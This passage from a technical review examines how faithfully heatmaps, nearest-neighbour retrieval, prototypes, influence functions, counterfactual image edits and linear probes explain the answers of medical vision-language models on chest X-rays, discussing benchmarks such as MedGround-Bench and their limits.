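| Raw attention, one head | Attention weights | 0.42 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights from all layers | 0.43 |
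| Grad-CAM | Hidden states and gradients | 0.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention weights and gradients | 0.60 |
| RISE, 64 masks | Output probabilities | 2.49 |
| Occlusion | Output probabilities | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients, 36 steps | Gradients at the input | 7.60 |

A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't get its weights or gradients, so it can use only occlusion and RISE, and only if the service returns probabilities.

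### MATEX, a combination for chest X-rays

Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, combined several kinds of map and added anatomical information from the radiology report. They used CLIP, a general-purpose model that scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "local consolidation in left mid lung". CLIP writes no text, so the match score serves as *s* and the problem of generated sentences doesn't arise. The final map is

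0.5 *A*_grad + 0.2 *A*_flow + λ_c (*C* ⊙ *A*_grad) + 0.2 (*M* ⊙ *A*_grad).

*A*_grad is a gradient map of the match score. *A*_flow averages the attention maps from all layers, with more weight on the later ones. The paper calls this rollout, although rollout normally multiplies the maps instead of adding them. *C* gives more weight to patches whose attention is stable across layers, and *M* gives more weight to the part of the film named in the report.

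For each patch, *C* = 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the patch's attention across layers. This version of CLIP normally divides an image into 49 patches, so attention weights average about 0.02 and σ will usually be similar. Unless the program rescales the attention first, *C* is then about 0.98 for almost every patch and filters very little.

*M* has more effect. A parser looks for phrases such as "left base" and multiplies the gradient map in the matching zone by up to λ_s, which Imran and colleagues tuned between 1.5 and 3.5. At the top of that range, and with λ_c at 0.35, the gradient counts about 1.5 times as much in the middle of the named zone as elsewhere. In their example, a report mentions an opacity in the left lower lung, but the raw map highlights the mediastinum, the area between the lungs. *M* moves the map towards the lung. But if CLIP did match the phrase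 to the mediastinum, the corrected map hides an error that the raw map showed. The explanation becomes more plausible because it includes information that the model may never have used.

MATEX may also have its left and right zones swapped. It assigns "right apex" to horizontal coordinates from 0.5 to 1.0, but radiologists view frontal films as if facing the patient, so the right lung appears on the left of the image. If the coordinates run from left to right as usual, the parser emphasizes the wrong lung.

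On MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with phrases and boxes from radiologists, MATEX did about as well as M2IB, an earlier method for CLIP. ROAR+, which retrains the model after masking the highest-scored areas, gave 37.9 for MATEX and 38.7 for M2IB. Confidence drop, where lower is better, was 0.51 for MATEX and 0.55 for M2IB. Imran and colleagues define it as the fall in confidence after masking the highlighted pixels, but by that definition a map that highlighted irrelevant pixels would score best. The measure makes sense only if the program kept the highlighted pixels and masked the others, as a sufficiency test does. Neither measure tests whether using the words in the report made the maps match the model's own computation more closely.

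### Testing maps where the evidence is known

Many evaluations compare heatmaps with boxes that radiologists drew. *XBench* (2025), for example, did this for CLIP-style models on 12,601 cases covering 36 diseases. Low overlap may mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that it correctly shows the model used something outside the box.

Xiong and colleagues tried to rule out the second cause. They took 6,170 findings that radiologists had marked in three chest X-ray datasets and turned each into a question, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They asked six open models these questions: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, and MedGemma 1.5. For each model, a question had to pass three filters.

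1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model, repaints the area inside the radiologist's boxes so that the finding disappears, and the model's answer changes.
3. RadEdit repaints the area outside the boxes, once with the instruction "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality", and the answer stays the same both times.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 samples for models that answered directly and 2,060 for models that reasoned step by step before answering. These 3,940 samples are about 5% of the candidates. When answering directly, MedGemma 1.5 answered about 66% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 16% of the questions passed all three filters.

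Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 attribution methods, the seven described above and four others. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. The other two prompt the model to identify the evidence, either as box coordinates or as a description that MedSAM, a segmentation model, turns into an outline.

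To compare heatmaps with the radiologist's boxes, the researchers kept the top tenth of each map's non-zero values, grouped neighbouring pixels, and drew a tight box around each group. IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the marked area and the radiologist's boxes, divided by their combined area. Precision is the percentage of the marked area inside the radiologist's boxes, and recall is the percentage of the boxes' area that the method marked. The table gives averages over the six models for direct answers.

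| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDr-CXR IoU | PadChest-GR IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, one head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| LRP | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
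| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 44.40 | 65.42 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Asking for a box | 8.24 | 15.24 | 17.73 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Asking for a description, with MedSAM | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU on ImaGenome, at 39.24, but this mostly reflects the size of the annotated boxes, because the method marked nearly the entire film. Its recall is 99.90, and its precision is almost identical to its IoU. Marking the entire film would give a recall of 100, and precision and IoU would both equal the fraction of the film inside the annotated boxes. Near-total marking also gave the highest score of the 11 on PadChest-GR. Converting the marked pixels to boxes may be part of the cause, because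 a thin group of pixels that stretches from corner to corner gets a box as large as the film.

Choosing a better threshold for each method and model raised the average IoU from 14.0 to 25.3 for raw attention, from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients, and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. That sounds like a large improvement. But the three scores of gradient-weighted attention, weighted by the number of samples, average 26.3, so after tuning these methods were about level with marking the whole film. (MedFocus, the concept-based method that Xiong and colleagues propose, scored 37.9.)

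The maps do somewhat better on precision. Randomly placed marks would have a precision equal to the fraction of the film that the boxes cover, which is about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. Occlusion reached 60%, 22% and 44%, or 1.5 to 2.9 times those values, although it misses much of the region that matters. Rollout stayed far below chance on all three datasets, as expected if its weight drifts to the first image tokens, which come from the top edge of the film.

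The 35 ImaGenome samples whose boxes covered the heart are the most relevant to the running case. On these samples, occlusion had an IoU of 39.1, compared with 22.7 for Grad-CAM and 20.3 for raw attention. The group is small, and some of the boxes also covered other regions.

Maps did worse when the model reasoned before answering. Xiong and colleagues used the probability of the whole generated text as *s*, and the IoU of Grad-CAM++ on ImaGenome fell from 30.5 without reasoning to 23.7 with it. The two figures come from different samples because they filtered the samples separately for each mode, but a fall is plausible when *s* includes many words that have little to do with the finding.

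### How far the filters can be trusted

The filters make the test a fairer measure of the maps but also narrow it. MedGround-Bench contains only correct answers that depend on the annotated box, so its scores don't apply to wrong answers or to right answers reached by a shortcut, which are the cases a hospital would most want explained.

Every question also concerns a finding that is present, so "Yes" is always the right answer. A model that answers "Yes" to almost every question passes the first filter and fails the second. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all the filters. Some of the other failures may be due to the image editor, RadEdit. If it leaves traces of the finding inside the box, "Yes" is still the correct answer.

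If a case passes the filters, the boxed area is necessary for the answer, but the model may still use evidence elsewhere, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the heart's outline and the surgical wires each raise the probability of "Yes", but the answer changes only when the outline is removed. A map that marks both describes the model accurately but has lower precision. The filters may also exclude the cases where the model judges heart size best, because a model that compares the heart's width with the chest's needs evidence from outside the heart box.

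Questions about large findings were more likely to be retained. Questions whose boxes covered more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the ImaGenome questions and 44.7% of the retained ones, which helps explain why marking the whole film scores so well. Small findings were also at a disadvantage because Xiong and colleagues reduced every film to 224 × 224 pixels, a quarter of the width that MedGemma's encoder accepts.

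None of this makes up for the weak methods' poor results. Xiong and colleagues chose the layer or head for the attention and Grad-CAM methods by their results on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions, which should have helped them. But the rankings don't transfer reliably to other models. On Lingshu-7B, a medical model they tested separately, Grad-CAM's recall on ImaGenome was 11%, compared with an average of 81% for the original six models, while occlusion reached a precision of 70%.

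### Do attention maps follow cause and effect?

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, included questions regardless of whether the answer depended on the annotated region. They ran three tests on the first MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent, a model specialised for chest X-rays. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as positive controls to show that the tests can detect a good map.

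- On 637 PadChest cases, they compared the attention inside the radiologist's box with the attention inside shifted and randomly placed boxes.
- On 643 CheXlocalize cases, they measured how much of a map's total score, or mass, fell inside the outline that a radiologist had drawn around the finding.
- On PadChest, they covered each of the 256 patches in turn with mid-grey, recorded the fall in the answer's margin, and correlated the resulting causal map with the attention map. Qwen3-VL had an 8 × 8 grid instead.

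In the first test, the original MedGemma had a coverage of 0.037 for the true box and 0.042 to 0.052 for the three kinds of control. So its attention was slightly lower over the finding than over arbitrary parts of the film.

The third test used Spearman's ρ, which is +1 if two maps rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. It was −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.050 and −0.168 for the two main fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL. Integrated gradients did no better, with −0.276 for the original MedGemma against the absolute size of the changes. (Raw attention had −0.263 on that version of the measure.)

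LLaVA-RAD was the exception, with a correlation of +0.137 between its attention map and its causal map. But its answer was the same with and without the image in 99.1% of cases, and only 0.5% of the causal map's mass fell inside the radiologist's boxes. Because the causal map contains almost no effects, the correlation is weak evidence about the quality of the attention map. CheXagent doesn't give access to the attention between text and image, so its attention map couldn't be included in the comparison.

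In the second test, no map from a language model placed more than 22% of its mass inside the radiologist's outline. The best raw attention map reached 21.4%.

That ceiling is weak evidence against the language models, because DenseNet's map placed only 20.9% there. DenseNet's highest-scoring point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention from the fully fine-tuned MedGemma and a higher share for gradient-weighted attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared each map with a shuffled version. They describe the classifiers' advantage over shuffling as larger, but for DenseNet this isn't true of every measure. Its gain in pixel average precision, which rewards maps that rank pixels inside the outline above those outside, was 0.074, compared with 0.107 for raw attention in one of the MedGemma versions. The classifiers' *p*-values are below 0.0001, which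 means their gains are unlikely to be chance, not that the gains are large. On these figures, the test doesn't clearly separate a good map from a bad one.

The insertion and deletion tests had the same difficulty. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds patches in order of their scores, highest first, while the deletion test removes them from the full image in the same order. If the map is faithful, the answer's score should rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, and the area under the curve summarises how early. DenseNet, the control, had an insertion area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order, a gain of 0.024. The language models differed from a random order by at most 0.024 in either direction, so the best of them may have matched the control.

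The correlations are stronger evidence, but they are small. A ρ of −0.098 means that one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the sign changed, with a ρ of +0.061 for the original MedGemma. These results suggest that attention is nearly unrelated to the causal map. The two are anti-correlated on PadChest, but this seems to depend on the dataset. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report this correlation for the classifiers, so it is unclear what value a good map would get.

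The causal map is also an imperfect standard. A grey square looks like an opacity on a black lung and a hole on a white heart, so covering a patch can add evidence as well as remove it. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and still found no positive correlation, so the grey fill alone is unlikely to explain the lack of one. Redundancy is a harder problem. If covering one patch of an enlarged heart barely changes the margin, the ranking of 256 patches is mostly noise, and even a perfect map would correlate weakly with it. RISE maps for the same models were almost uniform, even with 1,500 masks. But in MedGround-Bench, whose filters guarantee that some region matters, RISE marked that region more often than chance.

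The two maps also measure different things. Attention weights refer to image tokens, which also carry information from outside their own patches. A token from the corner of the film may contain a summary of the heart, so high attention to it could matter a great deal for the answer even if covering the corner changes nothing. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* found that medical models give background tokens unusually large vectors that draw attention away from the disease, which is compatible with this explanation. A weak correlation between the maps therefore shows that people shouldn't read an attention map as a picture of where the evidence was, but it doesn't show that the attention was useless.

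Work outside chest radiology supports that reading. *SurgXBench* (2025) found that models for surgical images often focused on clinically irrelevant regions even when their answers were correct. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* analysed over 50,000 samples from three general-purpose models and found almost no relationship between how concentrated the attention map was and whether the answer was right, although attention was causally necessary for the models' performance. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question predicted correctness much better.

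### Using a map that has passed a causal test

These results are a reason to test each heatmap before relying on it. The simplest test is to cover the highlighted region and compare the effect with that of covering other regions of the same size. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran this test on CheXagent, using the radiologists' boxes instead of a heatmap. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box reduced the answer's margin more than covering a random region did, by 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, and its confidence interval included zero. The same model can therefore depend on the marked region in one dataset without clearly doing so in another.

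In the running case, suppose that covering the highlighted heart lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.35, while covering other regions of the same size lowers it to 0.76 on average. The test should cover the whole region at once, because testing single patches would bring back the problem of redundancy. If the result holds for more than one fill, the map has highlighted a part of the film that this answer depended on.

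A radiologist can then look at that part again and decide whether it contains a good reason for the answer. This is most useful when the region is unexpected. If the map marks a pacemaker or a label at the edge of the film, and covering it changes the answer, the model has probably used a shortcut for this patient. Developers can collect such cases and check whether the same object affects the model's answers on other films. Researchers can also use a tested map to choose which part of the film to alter and to find image tokens whose internal features deserve closer examination.

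If the region is the heart, we can conclude less, because the fall from 0.80 to 0.35 could still come from a pacemaker lead or surgical wires rather than the heart's outline. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the model may have used evidence that appears in several places or relied on the note. If it relied on the note, the image's low modality share should already have been a sign of this.

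When a map is used to find a lesion, the right measure is its overlap with a radiologist's box, and the map doesn't have to be faithful to what caused the model's answer. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* uses a model's own explanation map to locate findings, by strengthening the image features that seem related to disease and suppressing the background. It reports a 20.74% improvement in localization over earlier methods across three chest X-ray datasets, without any additional pixel-level annotations.

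## Explaining an answer by similar cases and altered images

A causal test of a heatmap can't separate the effect of the heart's outline from that of the surgical wires in front of it. Example-based explanations let the doctor compare the film with another patient's case or an altered copy of the same film. There are four main kinds, each used to answer a different question.

| Explanation | Question it answers |
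|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Which other patients does the model represent in a similar way? |
| Prototypes | Which typical patterns, learned in training, does this film resemble? |
| Influential training cases | Which training cases pushed the model towards this answer? |
| Counterfactual image | Which change to this film would change the answer? |

### Nearest neighbours

An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent an input. Software can use it to find similar patients:

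1. Run the model on the patient's film and note, and save a vector *h* from one of its layers.
2. Do the same for every case in a reference collection.
3. Rank the cases by cosine similarity, *h* · *h*′ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h*′‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Show the closest cases with their confirmed diagnoses.

If four of the five closest patients had normal-sized hearts, the doctor has a reason to doubt the "Yes". But the vectors may be similar for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested whether a general-purpose image encoder, DINOv2, rates two images of the same patient as more similar than images of two different patients. On chest X-rays and brain scans, its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Chest X-rays also look much alike. In *Cross-Modal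 Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) dropped a similarity measure for X-rays because even arbitrary regions of different films could score as strongly similar. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the average for random pairs.

With multimodal data, two patients can have similar images but very different notes. Suppose another patient's film looks almost identical to the one in the running case, but the note describes a routine check before knee surgery. The similarity is 0.95 for the images and 0.20 for the notes. A third patient scores 0.60 on both. Ranking by image similarity puts the knee patient first, while ranking by the average of the two scores puts the third patient first (0.60 against 0.575). Averaging the vectors of all tokens implicitly sets how much the image and text each count. With 256 image tokens and 40 text tokens, the image gets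 86% of the weight.

The vector at the last position before the answer combines the image and text without hand-set weights, but two cases may have similar vectors only because the model is about to answer "Yes" to both. Showing the image and text similarities separately, next to the modality share, seems safer. If the answer was based on the note, a gallery of similar films explains the wrong input. No published study seems to have tested whether nearest neighbours explain the answers of a medical multimodal LLM.

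### Cases retrieved before and after the answer

Some systems search for relevant cases or documents before they answer and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieved text is part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. Cases retrieved after the answer can't have affected it through the prompt. They might have been in the training data, but their similarity to the current case isn't evidence that they influenced the answer. The doctor may see the same cases on screen either way, so the interface should show whether the search took place before or after the answer.

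A retrieved case may have no effect on the answer even when it is in the prompt. To test this, researchers can delete the case, or replace it with one that has the opposite diagnosis, and run the model again. If the probability of "Yes" stays at 0.80, the case illustrated the answer but did not influence it.

*Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine healthcare systems that plan and use tools over several steps. Most linked their answers to material they had retrieved while working, such as guidelines, research papers and databases. The review calls this example-based explanation, but it provides little evidence about explaining an answer by showing similar patients. None of the nine studies reported prospective use in a clinic.

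### Prototypes

A prototype is a vector that a network learns during training to represent a typical pattern, such as the rounded left border of an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). In a common design, the network compares the vector of every image patch with each prototype *k*, keeps the highest similarity *sₖ*, and calculates the score for a diagnosis as Σ *wₖsₖ*, where *wₖ* is the prototype's weight. Developers link each prototype to the closest patch in a training X-ray, so the doctor can see that patch beside the matching one from the patient's X-ray. If the patient's X-ray has a similarity of 0.9 to the heart-border prototype and that prototype's weight is 2, the match adds 1.8 to the score for cardiomegaly.

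These contributions are exact because the network computes its answer by adding them up. Readers still have to interpret why the network scored the two patches as similar, just as they have to interpret a heatmap.

Developers have to build prototypes into a model before training it, so *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups prototype models with self-explaining models rather than with methods that explain a finished model. Prototypes are still rare. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) counted 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, and only seven used prototypes, concepts or causal models. The design above suits a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. Prototypes seem to be untested on medical multimodal LLMs.

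### Training cases with high influence

The most direct way to find out whether a training case mattered is to retrain the model without it. This is typically infeasible, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), so researchers estimate the effect from gradients.

Let ℓ(*w*, *z*′) be the model's loss on the patient's answer, here −log *p*("Yes"), when its weights are *w*. One step of gradient descent on training case *z* moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(*w*, *z*), where η is the step size. If the step is small, it lowers the loss on the patient's answer by about η∇ℓ(*w*, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*, *z*′). TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up this product over checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training:

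influence(*z*, *z*′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(*wᵢ*, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*wᵢ*, *z*′).

For a model with two weights, one checkpoint, η = 0.01 and a gradient of (2, −1) for the patient's answer:

- training case A, with gradient (3, 1), scores 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, so it made "Yes" more likely;
- training case B, with gradient (−1, 2), scores 0.01 × (−2 − 2) = −0.04, so it made "Yes" less likely.

Influence functions, an older method, estimate how the loss on the case being explained, *z*′, would change if training gave case *z* slightly more weight. The formula is −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*), where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means *z* supports the answer. Garima and colleagues point out a weakness in judging a case by the effect of removing it. If the training data contains near copies of a film, removing one changes nothing, even though the copies together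 had a large effect. Hospital archives contain many series of similar films from the same patient, so this problem is probably common.

A single gradient for a model with 4 billion weights, such as MedGemma 1.5, takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of 500,000 training cases would take 4 petabytes per checkpoint. Otherwise, the gradients have to be recalculated for every question. The Hessian would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes compressing each gradient with a random projection so that it can be stored and reused. TracIn avoids the Hessian, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only some of the checkpoints may make its estimates less accurate.

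Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on small photographs. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. Mislabelled images should rank high. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. TracIn is therefore useful for cleaning a dataset, but this test doesn't show that it finds the true causes of a particular answer.

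Yao and colleagues applied influence functions to vision-language models of about 2 billion parameters on three tasks, one of which involved chest X-rays. They describe this size as near the practical limit for their full method on a single GPU. Solving directly for the Hessian term was unstable, and the ten most influential cases after 160 solver steps included none of the ten found after 10 steps. They therefore used an approximation that treats each layer separately.

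Yao and colleagues then removed the image and ranked the training cases again. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.80 and −0.56. The influential cases therefore depend on the image as well as the text. But it isn't obvious why removing the image should partly reverse the order, since unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero. They did not check their rankings by retraining, which they list as future work. The fine-tuned models answered only 43% and 45% of the X-ray questions correctly, with three possible answers per question.

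A hospital that downloads only a model's finished weights can't trace answers to the original training data, though it could still trace them to cases it used for its own fine-tuning.

### Showing one patient's record to explain another's

All three kinds of explanation so far may display a real person's film, and neighbours and influential cases may come with a note. Deleting the name is often not enough, because a rare syndrome, an unusual implant or the date of an operation can identify someone, especially in a small hospital. Including the note would make a multimodal example more informative, but it would also make the person easier to identify. Influential cases come from the training data, which may include data from other hospitals whose agreements allow training but not display.

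A hospital can limit the search to records that the doctor already has permission to open, or to a research collection whose terms allow this use. It can also show only a summary, such as "8 of the 10 most similar patients had an enlarged heart". A summary protects the patients better, but the doctor can't check whether the cases are comparable.

### Altering the patient's own film

A counterfactual image avoids most of this problem because it starts from the patient's own film. (The editing model learned from other people's films and could in principle reproduce parts of them.) Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, built their editor on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays. To remove a collapsed lung but leave the chest drain that treats it, RadEdit works as follows:

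1. A person or a dataset supplies an edit mask over the collapsed lung and a keep mask over the drain.
2. The program adds noise to the film until almost nothing of it remains, and records what it needs to rebuild the original.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps. Inside the edit mask, the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" steers the result. The program uses the noise estimate ε₀ + 15(ε₁ − ε₀), where ε₁ is the model's estimate with the prompt and ε₀ its estimate without it. The factor of 15 exaggerates the prompt's effect so that the finding disappears completely.
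4. Outside the edit mask, the program uses ε₀ alone, so the surroundings can adjust to the change.
5. After each step, the program restores the area inside the keep mask from the original.

Pérez-García and colleagues used 628 edited films to test a classifier for collapsed lungs. Its accuracy was 93.3% on ordinary test films but 17.9% on the edited ones, so it had mostly learned to recognise drains. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline the collapsed lung and the drain, scored 93.7% on the ordinary films and 81.7% on the edited ones. This much smaller drop suggests that poor editing wasn't the main cause of the first classifier's drop. These experiments covered only image classifiers and models that outline organs. Later work extended to multimodal LLMs, for example in the filters of MedGround-Bench.

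For the running case, a researcher would want three edited films: one with a normal-sized heart and the wires intact, one with the wires removed and the heart unchanged, and one with an edit of the same size in an area that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.80 for the original film and 0.77, 0.45 and 0.79 for the edited films, in that order. The model then relied on the wires far more than on the heart's size.

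### How an edit can mislead

An image editor can change more than the intended finding. When Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE, an editor without masks, it reduced the contrast and removed the chest drain together with the collapsed lung, because the diffusion model had learned that the two usually occur together. DiffEdit, which uses a single mask, could leave sharp edges at the mask's border. RadEdit's masks help only if there is little overlap between the finding and the objects to be kept. Cardiomegaly is therefore harder to edit than a small opacity, since surgical wires lie directly in front of the heart, and shrinking the heart also requires generating lung tissue where the heart used to be.

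The model under test may also react to traces of the editing. Gurram trained a model on images with erased findings and then showed it 125 images in which an unfamiliar tool had edited a different area. The model denied 43% of the findings, although all were still present, because it had learned to treat edited images as normal. Adding harmless edits to the training data reduced this rate to between 16% and 23%. Visual inspection isn't enough to rule out such traces, because two doctors could barely tell edited from unedited images (AUROC 0.54 and 0.55), while a small network trained for the purpose separated harmlessly edited images from the originals with an AUROC of 0.83.

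### Tests on medical multimodal models

Gurram's main experiment used 219 images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, each with a finding that experts had outlined. An inpainting tool, which fills a hole to match its surroundings, erased the finding in one copy and an area of the same shape elsewhere in another. The sensitivity gap is

P(denies or refers | finding erased) − P(denies or refers | other area erased),

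where "refers" means that the model passes the question to a human. A model that ignores the image has an expected gap of zero.

| Model | Claims the erased finding (%) | Sensitivity gap | Correct when the finding is intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1 | 0.470 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9 | 0.329 | 86.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9 | 0.306 | 88.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 54.3 | 0.283 | 67.4 |
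| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5 | 0.146 | 14.4 |
| MedScope-4B | 9.6 | 0.758 | 84.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL rarely claims an erased finding, but only because it rarely reports any finding. Gurram trained his own model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind, which partly explains its lead. MedScope-4B also missed all 48 collapsed lungs in an outside dataset.

Some of the claims behind the other models' alarming figures may be correct. Two trainee doctors examined 128 of the images without knowing which had been edited, and reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings of images with the finding erased. For chest X-rays, they did so in 9 of 12 readings of edited images and in 7 of 12 readings of unedited images without the finding. With so few readings and so many false alarms, we can't tell whether the erasures on X-rays worked.

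Colonoscopy provides better evidence. The doctors reported a finding about as rarely in erased images (3 of 12 readings) as in normal ones (2 of 12). Nine leading commercial models together still answered "Yes" when asked about 45% of 83 erased polyps, while detecting 96% of the intact ones. A confidence score can't replace such an experiment. On chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that didn't.

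Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's image, which leaves no editing traces but also changes the patient's other features. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses CLIP to pick a similar-looking replacement with a different correct answer. Gurram added a similar swap to MedScope's training, but the extra training had almost no effect because the model could already tell the two images apart easily.

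For a full report, each statement needs its own altered image. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method, CLEAR, that locates the image region for each phrase, disrupts that region and has the model write the report again. If the model still writes "the heart is enlarged" when the heart is unrecognisable, the phrase probably came from another source, such as the referral note. The model may also repeat the phrase because the program disrupted the wrong region, so someone has to check the location before concluding that the model ignored the image.

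## Testing what the model's internal layers encode and use

If changing the heart's size in a patient's X-ray doesn't change the model's answer, the vision encoder may not have encoded the size, or the language model may have received that information but based its answer on the clinical note. To distinguish these cases, researchers examine the activations, the vectors that each layer computes. A *probe* tests what information the activations contain, and *activation patching* tests whether they affect the output.

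### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

1. Run the finished model on 2,000 labelled films, always with the same question.
2. Save one vector *h* per film from one layer. In the encoder and after the projection, this can be the average over all patches. In the language model, it is usually the vector at the last position before the answer.
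3. Train a small classifier, *p*(effusion) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), on most of the films. The function σ converts any number to a probability, and only *w* and *b* change during training.
4. Measure the AUROC on films from other patients, then repeat for every layer.

If the AUROC were 0.93 at the end of the encoder, 0.92 after the projection, 0.91 in the middle of the language model and 0.65 at its last layer, the late layers would be the place to look for the problem. If it were already 0.65 at the end of the encoder, the encoder would be the first place to look.

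A drop in probe accuracy doesn't prove that information is gone, because a layer may have recoded it in a form that a linear classifier can't separate. If the projection is a single matrix *W*, then *w*·(*Wv*) = (*Wᵀw*)·*v*, so every linear probe after the projection is equivalent to one before it. Such a projection can't raise the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, and it can lower it only by discarding dimensions.

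*Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages in 14 open medical models, including MedGemma 1.5, using breast ultrasound, CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays. Its two-layer probes could also detect non-linear patterns. In the encoder, probe accuracy usually rose with depth and then levelled off, but on the X-rays it sometimes kept falling. The projection made almost no difference to accuracy. In some cases accuracy dropped sharply at the first language-model layer and then recovered. Later layers receive the image only through earlier ones, so the first layer must still have contained information that the probe missed.

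### A finding that models encode but deny

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, probed for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) using the last layer's vector at the position where the model begins its answer. Two of the models they tested, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "No" for all 864 films in a test set from ChestX-ray14, although half showed pneumothorax.

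| Model | Cases detected (%) | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of the probe | Probe, cases without a chest drain | Probe, second dataset (SIIM-ACR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.7 | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67.1 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.0 | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

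Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding but suppress it at the output. The column for the model's own score ("Yes" minus "No") suggests that "suppress" is too strong. Even in the failing models, this score tends to be slightly higher for collapsed lungs, although "Yes" never scores higher than "No".

In three of the four models, the gap also ranks the films better than the probe does. The gap is almost a linear function of the last layer's vector, so a linear probe with unlimited training data should at least match it. With fewer than 900 films, the probe did not match it, so a weak probe is poor evidence that information is missing.

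Chest drains may again have served as a shortcut. Every probe did much worse without the films that showed a drain, although only 92 positive cases remained. The probe could still have used drains in SIIM-ACR, which Kale and Bajwa regard as the decisive test because radiologists outlined each collapsed lung there. The outlines confirm the diagnosis but don't remove drains from the films.

### Control tasks

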